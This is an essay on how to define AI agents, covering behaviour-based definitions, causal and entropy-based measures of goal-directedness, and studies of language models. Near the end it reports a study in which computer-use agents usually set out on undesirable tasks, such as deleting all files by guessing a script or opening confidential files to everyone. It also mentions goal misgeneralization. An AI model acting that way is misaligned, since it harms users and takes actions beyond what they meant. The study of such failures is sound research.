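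(0.7 − 0.3) × *b* ≥ 40, so *b* must be at least £100.

A vending machine in the salesperson's place would also sell things on the firm's behalf, but a bonus would not change what it does, because it does not compare the results of its possible actions. The model applies only to a party that already chooses among actions by some standard of its own, which is an agent-level property. The contract then determines whom that party works for.

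The same holds for human representatives in law. An estate agent was able to pursue aims and make choices before taking on any clients, and lawyers can assume this ability because they usually deal with people. A definition of artificial agents has to settle whether a program has it, since computer scientists can't take that for granted.

Recording a system's principal is still useful. If a coding agent deletes a customer's files, the customer will want to know who owns the agent and who gave it the task, and a register like the one FIPA proposed would help them find out. But employees whose wages are wrong will ask the same questions about the payroll program, and they can get answers without anyone deciding whether the program is an agent.

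## The argument for defining agents by how they act

Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that would separate agents from ordinary programs. They reviewed ten existing definitions and suspected that each had grown out of the examples its author had in mind, as they admitted theirs did. Their own examples were people, most other animals, some mobile robots, software that runs in networks and databases, and the simulated creatures of artificial-life programs. They looked for what all of these share, and arrived at five conditions for being an "autonomous agent":

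- It is situated in an environment and is part of it. A robot whose only sensors are visual is not an agent in a place without light.
- It senses that environment and acts on it.
- It does so over time. A software agent, once started, typically keeps running until it stops itself.
- It pursues its own agenda. The agenda may come from evolution or from a designer. Franklin and Graesser imagine an agent whose only drive is to do what George tells it, and they count even this as pursuing its own agenda, though they place it near the edge of their definition.
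- Its actions affect what it senses later.

The payroll program fails two of these conditions. Its output does not normally affect what it senses later, since the hours people work next month do not depend on this month's payslips. It also does not persist, because it runs once and then "goes into a coma" until somebody calls it again.

This verdict is less secure than it looks. The variant that starts itself on a set day each month arguably does persist. Under a cumulative income tax like Britain's, each month's tax depends on the pay and tax recorded so far that year, so a program that reads its own records from last month is sensing the results of its earlier output. A payroll program with both features would meet every condition except perhaps having an agenda, and Franklin and Graesser say little about how to tell whether a program has one.

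Their two spell checkers make a clearer comparison because both do the same task. One of them corrects mistakes during typing. When it changes "teh" to "the", the corrected word becomes part of the text it reads next, and it is still running when the writer starts the following word. It therefore meets the two conditions that the ordinary spell checker fails, even though both may produce the same correct page.

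After Franklin and Graesser presented the paper, a panellist pressed them for a version of their definition that people could apply to real systems. They answered that people should describe the system's environment, what it can sense and do, its drives, and the mechanism that selects its actions, a list that does not include a user.

### The argument in four steps

Franklin and Graesser proposed a definition, but they did not set out a general argument against defining agents by their results. The following argument is a reconstruction that draws on their paper and on later work:

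1. A definition of agents should group together systems that behave alike when circumstances change.
2. Solved problems and services do not group systems in this way, because very different systems can solve the same problem or provide the same service.
3. Goal-directedness and rationality do, because they help people predict how a system will behave in new conditions.
4. So goal-directedness and rationality should replace problem solving and service in the definition.

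The argument about removing the beneficiary assumes that whether a system is an agent depends on how it works. Step 1 gives a reason to think so.

### What a definition is for

Categories differ in how many predictions they support. *Natural Kinds*, an article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contrasts gold with "footwear under $100". Anyone who learns that a lump of metal is gold can infer a good deal about it, because the atomic structure that makes it gold also explains its colour and how easily it bends. Someone who learns that a pair of shoes costs less than $100 can infer little else about the shoes.

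Step 1 requires "agent" to be more like "gold". *Agent*, a page from the research group Dovetail, claims that it can be. Dovetail describes an agent as having a boundary, inputs and outputs, a model of the world, a representation of values, and a mechanism that uses the model and the values to choose actions. It says that this concept "carves nature at its joints", and cites as evidence that several lines of inquiry have converged on it. Chai and Railton claim more modestly that capacities such as representing one's surroundings, having goals and learning form a "functional kind", meaning that together they enable a system to pursue a goal over time and in varied circumstances. But they observe that definitions of "agent" vary with people's purposes.

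Those purposes are a problem for step 1. "Footwear under $100" is a useful category for someone with $100 to spend, and a company that wants its staff paid on time has a similar reason to group software by what it delivers. Engineers also often start from results. *Intelligent Agents* advises them to score a system by what they want in its environment, not by how they think it should behave. A cleaning robot that earns points for the dirt it collects could dump the dirt back on the floor and collect it again, so it is better to award points for a clean floor.

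*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) discusses what lawmakers need from a definition of "AI". A legal definition should cover the things that need regulating and little else, and courts must be able to apply it. Definitions based on achieving goals include game-playing programs, which do not need regulating. Definitions based on rationality are vague, because no system always takes the best action and it is unclear how often it would have to. Schuett recommends that lawmakers start from the risks they want to reduce, then name the techniques, applications and capabilities that cause them, such as facial recognition.

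One of Schuett's criticisms supports the argument. A definition that requires a system to achieve its goals would leave out a self-driving car that cannot reliably identify pedestrians, even though such a car is dangerous. The car still steers towards a destination, so a definition based on goal-directedness would include it.

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind The Gap*, argue that the law should pay more attention to how systems work. They compared eleven legal and policy frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. The European Union's AI Act, the OECD and the American standards agency NIST all define AI systems by outputs that can influence an environment. Osmond and Jego think these definitions miss the source of the risk. In their view, a huge model that only generates text in a single pass has no agency, while a smaller, older model that runs in a loop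 and can write to a database has a lot. A regulator who wants to protect the database has to ask whether the model runs in a loop and what it has permission to do.

However, step 1 is too broad. A law on unpaid wages could sensibly treat the payroll program and a coding agent with access to the company's bank account the same way, because the employees have the same complaint in either case. Lawmakers wouldn't need to call the payroll program an agent, but they would be right to group the two systems by results. Step 1 is plausible only for definitions meant to help people explain and predict what systems do.

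Russell and Norvig remark that the notion of an agent is a tool for analysing systems. If it is just a tool, perhaps no definition of "agent" is the correct one, and the whole argument might seem pointless. Franklin and Graesser endorsed the remark, and wrote that the issue is "not truth or falsity, but what's useful in communicating about agents". The calculator example from the same passage is still in the 2022 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, and I2AI's lecture notes, *Environments & Agents*, quote it from there.

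But some ways of using the word "agent" are more useful than others for a given purpose. Russell and Norvig themselves decline to call a calculator an agent because doing so hardly helps anyone understand it, presumably since anyone who knows arithmetic can already predict what it will display. This is much the same standard as in step 1. Their remark does weaken the conclusion to a claim about the most useful way to use the word for a certain purpose. Whether there is any further fact about which systems are agents depends on the role of the observer.

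### Different systems with the same results

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. A plumber who wanted to stop the flow of water could have used a plug with the same result. If the pipe had been wider, the plumber would have chosen a bigger plug, but the rock would have been the same size and water would have run past it, a difference that cannot be seen by looking at the blocked pipe.

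Trained systems can differ in the same way. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that learns to reach a coin in a fixed place. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent may still avoid obstacles but go to the wrong place. An agent that had learned to look for the coin could have behaved identically in training.

These examples involve a single task, and a long and varied record might be more informative. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem to this effect. They consider a system that receives a goal along with its other inputs. The goal can be a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences: one of their examples is a robot that has to repair a machine or else find an engineer. Suppose that for every such goal the system's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times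 the best possible chance. Then anyone who knows the system's policy can use it to estimate how the environment behaves. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one given state to another, the estimate is wrong by at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

When the system is given either–or goals, its choice indicates which alternative is more likely to succeed, and many such choices narrow down the probabilities. For *P* = 0.5 and *n* = 51, the error is at most 0.10 if the system always does as well as possible (δ = 0), and at most about 0.14 if it does only half as well (δ = 0.5). A system that can achieve enough different goals must therefore contain a predictive model of its environment, however it was built or trained.

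The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the system, and rules that stay the same. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of these assumptions and extends the result to less general agents. But Richens and colleagues also showed that nothing useful follows about a system that is good only at goals it can reach with its next action.

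Step 2 therefore needs a qualification. We learn little about how a system works from one solved problem, or from years of the same service, but we learn a lot from its success at many different goals. Problem solving still fails as a criterion, because the theorem is about what the system *would* achieve if someone gave it any of a large set of goals, including goals that nobody ever gives it. That is a fact about its policy, and it is close to what goal-directedness means. Chai and Railton make the related argument that part of what distinguishes a system that can solve problems itself from one whose problems are solved by chance is that it keeps adjusting to the results of what it does.

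### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

An online introduction, *What is an agent?*, has a simple example that supports step 3. A system gives people advice, and they begin to do the opposite of whatever it recommends. An agent whose goal is for people to succeed switches to the opposite advice, while a system that is not an agent keeps giving the same advice.

Suppose the adviser tells drivers which of two roads to take, and only one road is clear. Let *q* be the probability that a driver follows the advice. The driver takes the clear road with probability *q* if the adviser names that road, and with probability 1 − *q* if it names the blocked one. An adviser that aims to get drivers onto the clear road should therefore name that road when *q* is above one half and the blocked road when *q* is below one half. If *q* falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the success rate of a program that always names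 the clear road falls from 90% to 10%. The goal-directed adviser has the same record as this program until it detects the change, and then its success rate returns to 90%.

An earlier version of *What is an agent?* was more careful, saying that the agent would look for other ways to achieve its goal and that reversing its advice was one possibility. The agent might instead explain its reasons. It also needs a way to find out what people do with its advice. MYCIN had none, so it would have repeated its recommendations however often physicians did the opposite.

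Dovetail's page gives a general reason to expect goal-directed systems to adapt. Actions that help in some environments could do harm in others, as naming the clear road does when drivers start doing the opposite of what they are told. A system that reliably succeeds in many environments must therefore use information about which one it is in.

Kenton and colleagues base their definition on this kind of adaptation. They define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would probably change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A thermostat doesn't meet the definition, because if someone replaced the heater with a machine that cools, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, making the room colder. Franklin and Graesser count the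 thermostat as an agent, so people who define agents by how they act can still disagree about particular cases.

Predicting a goal-directed system's behaviour also requires knowing what its goal is. An adviser whose goal was to tell the truth would keep naming the clear road whatever drivers did, just like the fixed program. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) notes that several goals may be consistent with a model's behaviour in a given setting. In the coin example, "reach the coin" and "reach the place where the coin always is" fit the training record equally well, so success in training does not show which goal the agent has. The two goals lead to different predictions about what the agent will do when the coin is moved, so an experiment can decide between them.

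Even when a system's goal seems clear, the system may pursue it only within limits. *Intelligent Agents* describes the female sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check the burrow, and then drags the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, even after dozens of repetitions. The goal of stocking the burrow explains why she drags the caterpillar, but someone who relied on that goal alone would expect her to stop checking sooner.

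Research on language models raises a bigger difficulty. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models go wrong by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They generally ran a model at least 30 times on each task and split its error into bias, which stays the same from run to run, and variance, which doesn't. For example, if a coding agent fails exactly one of ten tests on every run, all of its error is bias when it always fails the same test, but 90% is variance when the failed test is random each time. They found that the share due to variance grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, on both science questions and coding tasks.

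If models become erratic on long tasks, their goals may be a poor guide to what they will do on the sort of work people give to agents. However, the finding is about errors, and erratic errors are compatible with having a goal. Arrows scattered evenly around a bullseye suggest an archer who is aiming at it but shooting badly. In one family of models, the larger ones made fewer errors, and their errors on easy questions were more consistent. The evidence suggests that a model's goal is a better guide to what it will tend to achieve than to how it will fail. The models studied all dated from 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

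### Replacing the old criteria or adding to them

Step 4 does not quite follow from the other three. A definition could require an agent to be goal-directed and also to solve a problem or provide a service. Some definitions already combine facts about a system's effects with facts about how it selects its behaviour. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* lists interaction with an environment alongside goal-directed behaviour, learning and autonomy. Franklin and Graesser's definition is also mixed, since the payroll program fails to qualify as an agent partly because its output does not affect its later input.

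A definition probably needs some condition of this kind, because a system that affects nothing cannot bring about any outcome. But affecting an environment is different from benefiting someone in it. Suppose two writers use the same spell checker, which corrects mistakes as they type. It helps one of them, but the other is transcribing old letters in their original spelling and has to undo every correction. Both copies of the program would respond in the same way to any given text. If agents had to provide a service, one copy might count as an agent and the other might not. The definition would then separate systems that behave alike, which step 1 was meant to prevent.

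Tasks and services can still be useful for distinguishing kinds of agent. Franklin and Graesser suggest classifying software agents by the tasks they perform, and give email-filtering agents as an example. Such a program would be an agent because of how it acts, and its task would determine what kind of agent it is.

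## Goal-directedness: what it is and how it can be measured

If goal-directedness helps to define agents, people need a way to tell which systems have it. Some researchers have checked whether a system uses feedback. Others have asked whether it adapts when the effects of its actions change, or how well its behavior can be predicted by assuming it has a goal. These tests often give the same result, but their results can differ even for a device as simple as a bottle cap.

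### Feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, wanted a definition of purpose that would cover both animals and machines. Their article grew out of wartime engineering. As Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

Rosenblueth and colleagues looked at an object's input (outside events that modify it) and output (the changes it makes in its surroundings), but not its internal structure. They called behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. A torpedo that seeks out its target meets this definition, but a clock does not, even though its maker had a purpose, because its hands are not heading for any final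 position.

Purposeful behaviour in this sense needs signals from the goal. When these signals keep arriving during the action and correct it, they provide negative feedback. A cat chasing a mouse also uses prediction, running towards where the mouse will be, much as the anti-aircraft device was supposed to aim ahead of the plane. Feedback can also fail. A patient with a disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement, may try to drink from a glass of water but swing it more and more widely as it nears the mouth, until the water spills.

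A thermostat's feedback loop runs from the room to the sensor, the switch, the boiler and back to the room. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, which looks back on work on such loops, stresses that energy did not matter in them and that "it was information that went around the circuit".

Feedback helps when something disturbs the system. Suppose a house settles at 30 degrees above the outdoor temperature if the boiler runs all the time, and proportionally less if it runs part of the time. A timer that runs the boiler for twenty minutes in every hour then keeps the house 10 degrees warmer than outdoors. When it is 10 degrees outside, the house stays at 20, as it would with a thermostat set to 20. If the outdoor temperature falls to 0, the timer lets the house cool to 10, while the thermostat runs the boiler for forty minutes in every hour and keeps the house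 at 20. At −10 the thermostat has to run the boiler continuously, and below that it can no longer keep the house at 20. One simple measure of persistence is the range of disturbances over which a system still reaches the outcome.

Persistence alone is too weak a test, because a marble in a bowl also returns to the same place after a push. Rosenblueth and colleagues counted behaviour as active, rather than passive, only if the object itself supplies the energy. This excludes the marble, which rolls back with energy from the push, but includes a boiler, which burns fuel.

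A more serious problem is that feedback helps only if the corrections move the system toward its goal. A thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater still has a feedback loop, but it cannot detect that its corrections are moving the temperature further from the target.

### Changing what the actions do

Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent only if it would change its policy when its actions affected the world differently. They also give a procedure for testing this, which they illustrate with a mouse on ice.

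The mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. Because of the ice, it ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75, and otherwise slides to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. The test then goes roughly as follows:

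1. List the variables (the mouse's choice, where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese) and the rule behind each. The rule behind the choice is the mouse's policy. The numbers *p* and *q* describe the other two.
2. Change one of those numbers, keep the other fixed, and give the mouse enough trials to learn about the change. If *q* falls to 0.1, left becomes the better choice. Left is also better if *q* stays at 0.9 but *p* falls to 0.25, so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. An agent pursuing the cheese should switch to left in both cases.
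3. Remove the effects of the choice, for example by carrying the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses, and then move the cheese again. If the mouse had been choosing in order to get the cheese, its policy should stop responding. A weathervane fails this step. It responds to the wind, but it would go on doing so even if the direction it pointed in affected nothing.
4. Separate ends from means. Hand out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up, and change how slippery the ice is. A mouse that only wants cheese will ignore the change. A mouse that likes the right-hand square for its own sake will still allow for it.

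If the mouse behaves as expected at each step, the procedure identifies its choice as a decision and the cheese as the goal. Kenton and colleagues proved that the procedure gives the right answer under certain assumptions. The most demanding assumption is that an agent always responds to a change in the best possible way, which few real systems do. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure can still find decisions, but it may also identify some that are not there. Its results also depend on which variables the experimenter includes.

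The system must be able to find out about the change, or it might fail to adapt only because it lacks this information. People can be told about the change, but an ordinary thermostat has no input that could detect that someone has replaced the heater.

Like the thermostat, many trained networks would not adapt if their actions had different effects. If the rules of Go changed so that the player with less territory won, a trained network would keep playing for more. Running the training again under the new rules would produce a different network. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that a training process can be an agent even though the network it produces generally is not, and that a thermostat counts as an agent only together with the people who design it. This does not settle whether the designers' goal is also the thermostat's own.

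The coding agent is a harder case because its model no longer changes but can still read new information. Suppose someone swaps the commands for saving and discarding a change and mentions this in the project's notes. An agent that reads the notes will probably switch which command it uses for each. If "policy" means a rule from the agent's whole history to its next action, the policy stays the same, because the notes are part of the history. Kenton and colleagues deal with this by treating each of the mouse's trials as a separate game and looking at the rule the mouse settles on after many of them. Applied to the coding agent, this means comparing how it works on tasks before and after it learns of the swap, and by that comparison it adapts.

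Miehling and colleagues build on Kenton and colleagues' definition, but require three abilities that come in degrees: acting towards an objective, representing how actions lead to outcomes, and adapting when that relation changes. They say language models adapt through context, without any change to the model itself.

Adapting *well* to many such changes requires a good deal of knowledge. Levine illustrates a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt with an agent that chooses between two treatments. Treatment A cures 80% of patients with a certain hidden feature and no others, while treatment B cures 60% of patients without the feature and no others. If a share α of patients have the feature, A is better when 0.8α is greater than 0.6(1 − α), so an agent that chooses correctly switches from B to A when α passes about 43%. An agent that thought each treatment equally effective in its own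 group would switch at 50%. We can therefore infer something about what the agent believes the treatments do from the point at which it switches. Richens and Everitt showed that, under some technical conditions, observing enough of these switches makes it possible to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that matter to the agent's goal.

### Predicting behaviour from a goal

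The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed what he called the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In his view, we are justified in crediting a system with goals when this helps us predict what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random:

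MEG(π, *U*) = max over *m* in *M*(*U*) of E[ Σ over *D* of ( log₂ *m*(*D* | Pa(*D*)) − log₂ (1 ÷ |dom(*D*)|) ) ]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the system's actual policy, and *U* is the utility function that describes the goal.
- *D* is a decision, and Σ adds up the results for all the system's decisions.
- Pa(*D*), short for the "parents" of *D*, is whatever directly influences the decision, such as a temperature reading.
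- |dom(*D*)| is the number of available actions, so 1 ÷ |dom(*D*)| is the probability that a random guess gives to each of them.
- *m* is a predictor. It gives the probability of each action on the assumption that the system pursues *U* with a certain degree of success.
- *M*(*U*) is the set of all such predictors. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, it contains the most random policy that achieves it. Using the most random one avoids assuming anything about the system beyond how well it does.
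- E is the average over what happens when the system follows π, and "max" selects the predictor that does best.

If there is only one decision, the predictors have a simple form. The probability of action *d* in situation *s* is

*m*(*d* | *s*) = e^(β*u*(*d*, *s*)) ÷ Σ over *d*′ of e^(β*u*(*d*′, *s*))

where *u*(*d*, *s*) is the expected utility of the action and β says how reliably the system picks good ones. When β is 0, all actions are equally likely. As β grows, the best action becomes almost certain, and when β is negative, worse actions are more likely than better ones.

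Take a heater in a room that is equally often cold and warm. It has two actions, on and off, and the goal is a comfortable room. Turning on when the room is cold and off when it is warm are right and have utility +1, and the other two combinations are wrong and have utility −1. A random guess gives the heater's action a probability of ½, and log₂ ½ = −1. A predictor that expects the right action with probability *r* therefore scores, for a heater that is right a fraction *a* of the time,

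*a* log₂ *r* + (1 − *a*) log₂ (1 − *r*) + 1

This is highest when *r* = *a*. For a heater that is right 90% of the time, the best predictor has a β of about 1.1, and the score is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 1, or about 0.53.

| What the heater does | Right actions | MEG for a comfortable room |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts correctly | 100% | 1 bit |
| Acts correctly nine times in ten | 90% | about 0.53 bits |
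| Stays on all the time | 50% | 0 bits |
| Always acts wrongly | 0% | 1 bit |

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give smaller numbers than base-2 logarithms. In their example, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, equivalent to about 0.28 bits.

A bit here is a unit of evidence. A switch set by coin flips would match the perfect heater once with probability 1/2, but ten times in a row with probability 1/1,024. Systems with more options can produce more evidence at each step. A single move in Go, chosen from 200 legal moves, could yield up to 7.6 bits, compared with at most 1 bit for the heater's switch. A raw score seven times as high therefore doesn't show that a Go program is seven times as goal-directed as a heater.

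The last row of the table looks odd because a heater that always makes the room less comfortable gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistently bad results are as unlikely to happen by accident as consistently good ones. They also suggest a version that gives a negative score to any policy that does worse than chance. In that version, the thermostat wired to an air conditioner would score −1 bit per decision if cold and warm readings remained equally common.

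Even a perfect system can get a low score if its goal is easy. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated grid where an agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushed it off course. When they widened the goal from one square to three, the best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 16.8. More policies reach a larger goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to.

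The score also depends on which goal is tested. A heater that stays on all the time scores zero for comfort, but would score a full bit for making the room as hot as possible. Any behaviour fits some goal, so a high score means little unless the set of possible goals is limited. A system's score may also be misleadingly low if nobody tests for the goal it is pursuing.

### The bottle cap

*Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, by the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan, criticises definitions of optimisation based only on results. Under one such definition, a system optimises for a goal if the goal is better achieved than it would be if the system were missing or had its parts randomly rearranged. A bottle cap just sits on the bottle, yet it meets this definition, because the water would be more likely to spill if the cap were missing or its plastic were in some random shape.

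The feedback test gives the right answer, because the cap receives no signal from the water and corrects nothing. The causal test does too, because the cap would stay the same size if the opening were wider, like the rock that blocks a pipe. Any adaptation would come from the manufacturer, who would make a bigger cap.

MEG does less well. If someone models the cap as having two possible actions, holding the water in and letting it out, the cap always takes the action that best serves the goal of keeping water in, so it scores a full bit. If the goal is instead to hold the water in during storage and let it out when someone wants a drink, and the two situations are equally common, the cap scores zero, like the heater that stays on. Modelling the cap as having only one possible action would also give zero, but that result comes from how someone chose to describe the cap.

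MEG's weakness is that it uses only a system's behaviour in the conditions where someone observes it. MacDermott and colleagues recognise this and suggest also measuring the score after interventions of the kind Kenton and colleagues describe. One such intervention could swap the effects of the cap's two supposed actions, in which case the cap would go on "holding" and the water would run out.

The range of circumstances in which a system persists is a useful measure of persistence, but it does not show how the system persists. This is a problem for another possible reply, that a cap differs from a real optimiser only in how many circumstances it can withstand. A device that detected a leak and tightened itself would keep the water in through more kinds of trouble than an ordinary cap, but so would a thicker cap, which adjusts nothing.

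Filan later found the opposite problem with the same definition. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes optimisers whose absence would make no difference to whether the goal is achieved. For example, a house could have a second thermostat that takes over whenever the first fails. Removing the first would then leave the temperature unchanged, even though the first had been controlling it until then.

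Filan concludes that agency is "a mechanical fact about the workings of a system". If he is right, behavioural tests give indirect evidence of agency, and researchers should also look inside systems where they can.

### Ability and pursuit in language models

A system may miss a goal because it lacks the ability to reach it, like the patient who spills the water, or because it does not use the ability it has. MEG does not separate the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to do so by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

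goal-directedness = (*R* − *R*₀) ÷ (*R*\* − *R*₀)

Here *R* is the model's average result, *R*₀ is the average result of acting at random, and *R*\* is the best average result its abilities allow. A score of 1 means the model uses its abilities fully, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. The blocks were 5 to 10 centimetres tall, and the model could measure them as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of around 10%. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a model that measures well could average 17 but actually averages 16.5. It gains 1.5 centimetres over random choice out of a possible 2, so its goal-directedness is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. A model that measures badly might be able to average only 16, but if it does, it scores 1, even though its towers are shorter.

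To estimate *R*\*, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately. They asked the model only to work out the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then ran simulations in which they added errors of that size to the true heights, picked the two blocks that seemed tallest, and calculated the true height of the resulting tower.

The other tasks worked similarly. In one, the model had to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible. In another, it also had to build the towers, while 20% of its actions were replaced by random ones and Wikipedia excerpts sometimes appeared as distractions. The last task combined measuring the blocks, planning the towers and building them. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025.

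Most models did not use their abilities fully, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

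The task of building equal towers shows the difference between ability and pursuit most clearly. No model did it perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had very high goal-directedness, so their mistakes came mostly from limited ability. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers to a given plan but did no better than the others on the full task, so their goal-directedness was lower.

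Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on the measuring task when instructed to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. But even with encouragement, it fell well short of what its abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is partly a stable trait of a model.

The method's main weakness is that it estimates ability from performance, which also depends on effort. A model that measured every block only once, whether or not measuring was the whole task, would seem to have poor ability and full goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks require less goal-directedness than long ones, which is plausible but hard to check from behaviour alone. The method also does not measure competing goals that a model may have from its training, such as keeping its answers short.

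Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internals to find out why it made mistakes. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. On the smallest grids, 97% of its moves were optimal, compared with 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model did not seem to rely on a particular layout.

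Arghal and colleagues then trained a small separate network to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed maps were blurry, but they usually put the model and the goal in about the right place. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. The model may therefore have made many of its errors while trying to reach the goal using an inaccurate map.

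This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. There are only four directions, so some wrong moves would match a slightly wrong map by chance. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed maps, which is surprising if those maps show what the model believed. The match improved when Arghal and colleagues allowed for several possible positions of the model and the goal, but this also gives each move more chances to count as right. When they altered the model's internal activity at a single layer, its moves did not change, so they could not show that the information they had found guided them.

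Some errors looked more like failures to pursue the goal. When Arghal and colleagues put a useless key on the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short, it usually took the one with the key, and it reached the goal slightly less often than when there was no key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. When the same model needed a key to open a locked door, it opened the door and reached the goal in every run.

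Agents can also pursue a goal too readily. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models that operated a computer with a mouse and keyboard, using 90 tasks that a careful assistant would question or refuse. One task was to create a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a disk that was far too small. Another language model judged separately whether each agent set out to do the undesirable thing and whether it succeeded. On average, the agents set out to do it in 81% of tasks and completed it in 41%. The gap was largest for a small model, Llama-3.2-11B, which tried in 89% of tasks and succeeded in 18%. A test that counted only completed actions would have made this model look the safest of the nine, even though it completed fewer mostly because it was less able.

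Models put too little effort into building towers but were too determined on a computer. Both findings may come from a tendency to get on with a task instead of checking first. In one of Shayegani and colleagues' tasks, the user asked an agent to run a script that tidied up a folder. There were two scripts, and agents often guessed which one the user meant from its name, without reading it, and deleted all the files. Guessing from the name is much like measuring a block once and starting to build.

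In another task, the user asked an agent to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them. An agent that changes the permissions follows the instruction but defeats its purpose. Whether it counts as highly goal-directed depends on whether the goal is to follow the instruction or to protect the files.

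## Whose goals count: the designer's, the user's or the system's own

In the case of the confidential files, the user's instruction and purpose were different goals, and the agent's developers presumably wanted something else, such as an agent that would stop and ask about the request. People could call any of these the agent's goal, and definitions of agency rarely specify which one matters.

Many definitions mention the designer. Jennings's agents act to meet their "design objectives". In a definition that Franklin and Graesser quote, Pattie Maes of MIT says that autonomous agents realise goals or tasks "for which they are designed". Tomczyk (*I Act Therefore I Live?*, 2024) finds the same idea in AI research generally, where an agent is a relatively autonomous system that operates for a purpose its designer has specified.

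This wording is awkward for anyone who wants goal-directedness to replace service as a criterion. People usually design things to be useful to somebody, so if a system's goal is whatever its designer built it for, having a goal usually amounts to serving someone. A vending machine's goal, for example, would be to sell drinks, and it would pursue that goal by selling them.

### Luck and d'Inverno's hierarchy

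Luck and d'Inverno, in *A Conceptual Framework for Agent Definition and Development*, accept this result. They think that acting *for* someone or something is what defines an agent, and that acting alone is not enough. Their framework has four levels, each a special case of the one above it:

- An entity is a collection of attributes, such as being blue or stable.
- An object is an entity that can also perform actions, meaning that it can change its environment.
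- An agent is an object with at least one goal, which is a state of affairs to be achieved in the environment.
- An autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation, which is a desire or preference that can lead it to generate goals.

An object can have a goal simply because somebody ascribes one to it. In Luck and d'Inverno's example, a teacup becomes a café customer's agent when the customer fills it with tea, because it then serves the customer's purpose. It would also be an agent if someone used it as a paperweight. If it serves no one, it is only an object. A waiter who finds the cup half full has to work out whether it is still storing tea for somebody before taking it away.

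Luck and d'Inverno admit that the example of the cup is counter-intuitive. On their account, the cup also stops being an agent when the customer walks out, although the cup itself hasn't changed. They accept this, and describe the agency of anything that is not autonomous as transient.

Their mathematics shows how little an ascribed goal does. They treat an agent's next actions as a function of three things:

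next actions = *f*(goals, perceptions, environment)

For an agent without perceptions, such as a cup, they let the function depend on the environment alone, as it does for an ordinary object. They say that such an agent gains no extra functionality from having goals. A goal makes more difference to their other example, a factory robot that fits tyres to cars. The robot may be able to perceive that a car is red and that a tyre is flat, but its goal leads it to attend to the tyre.

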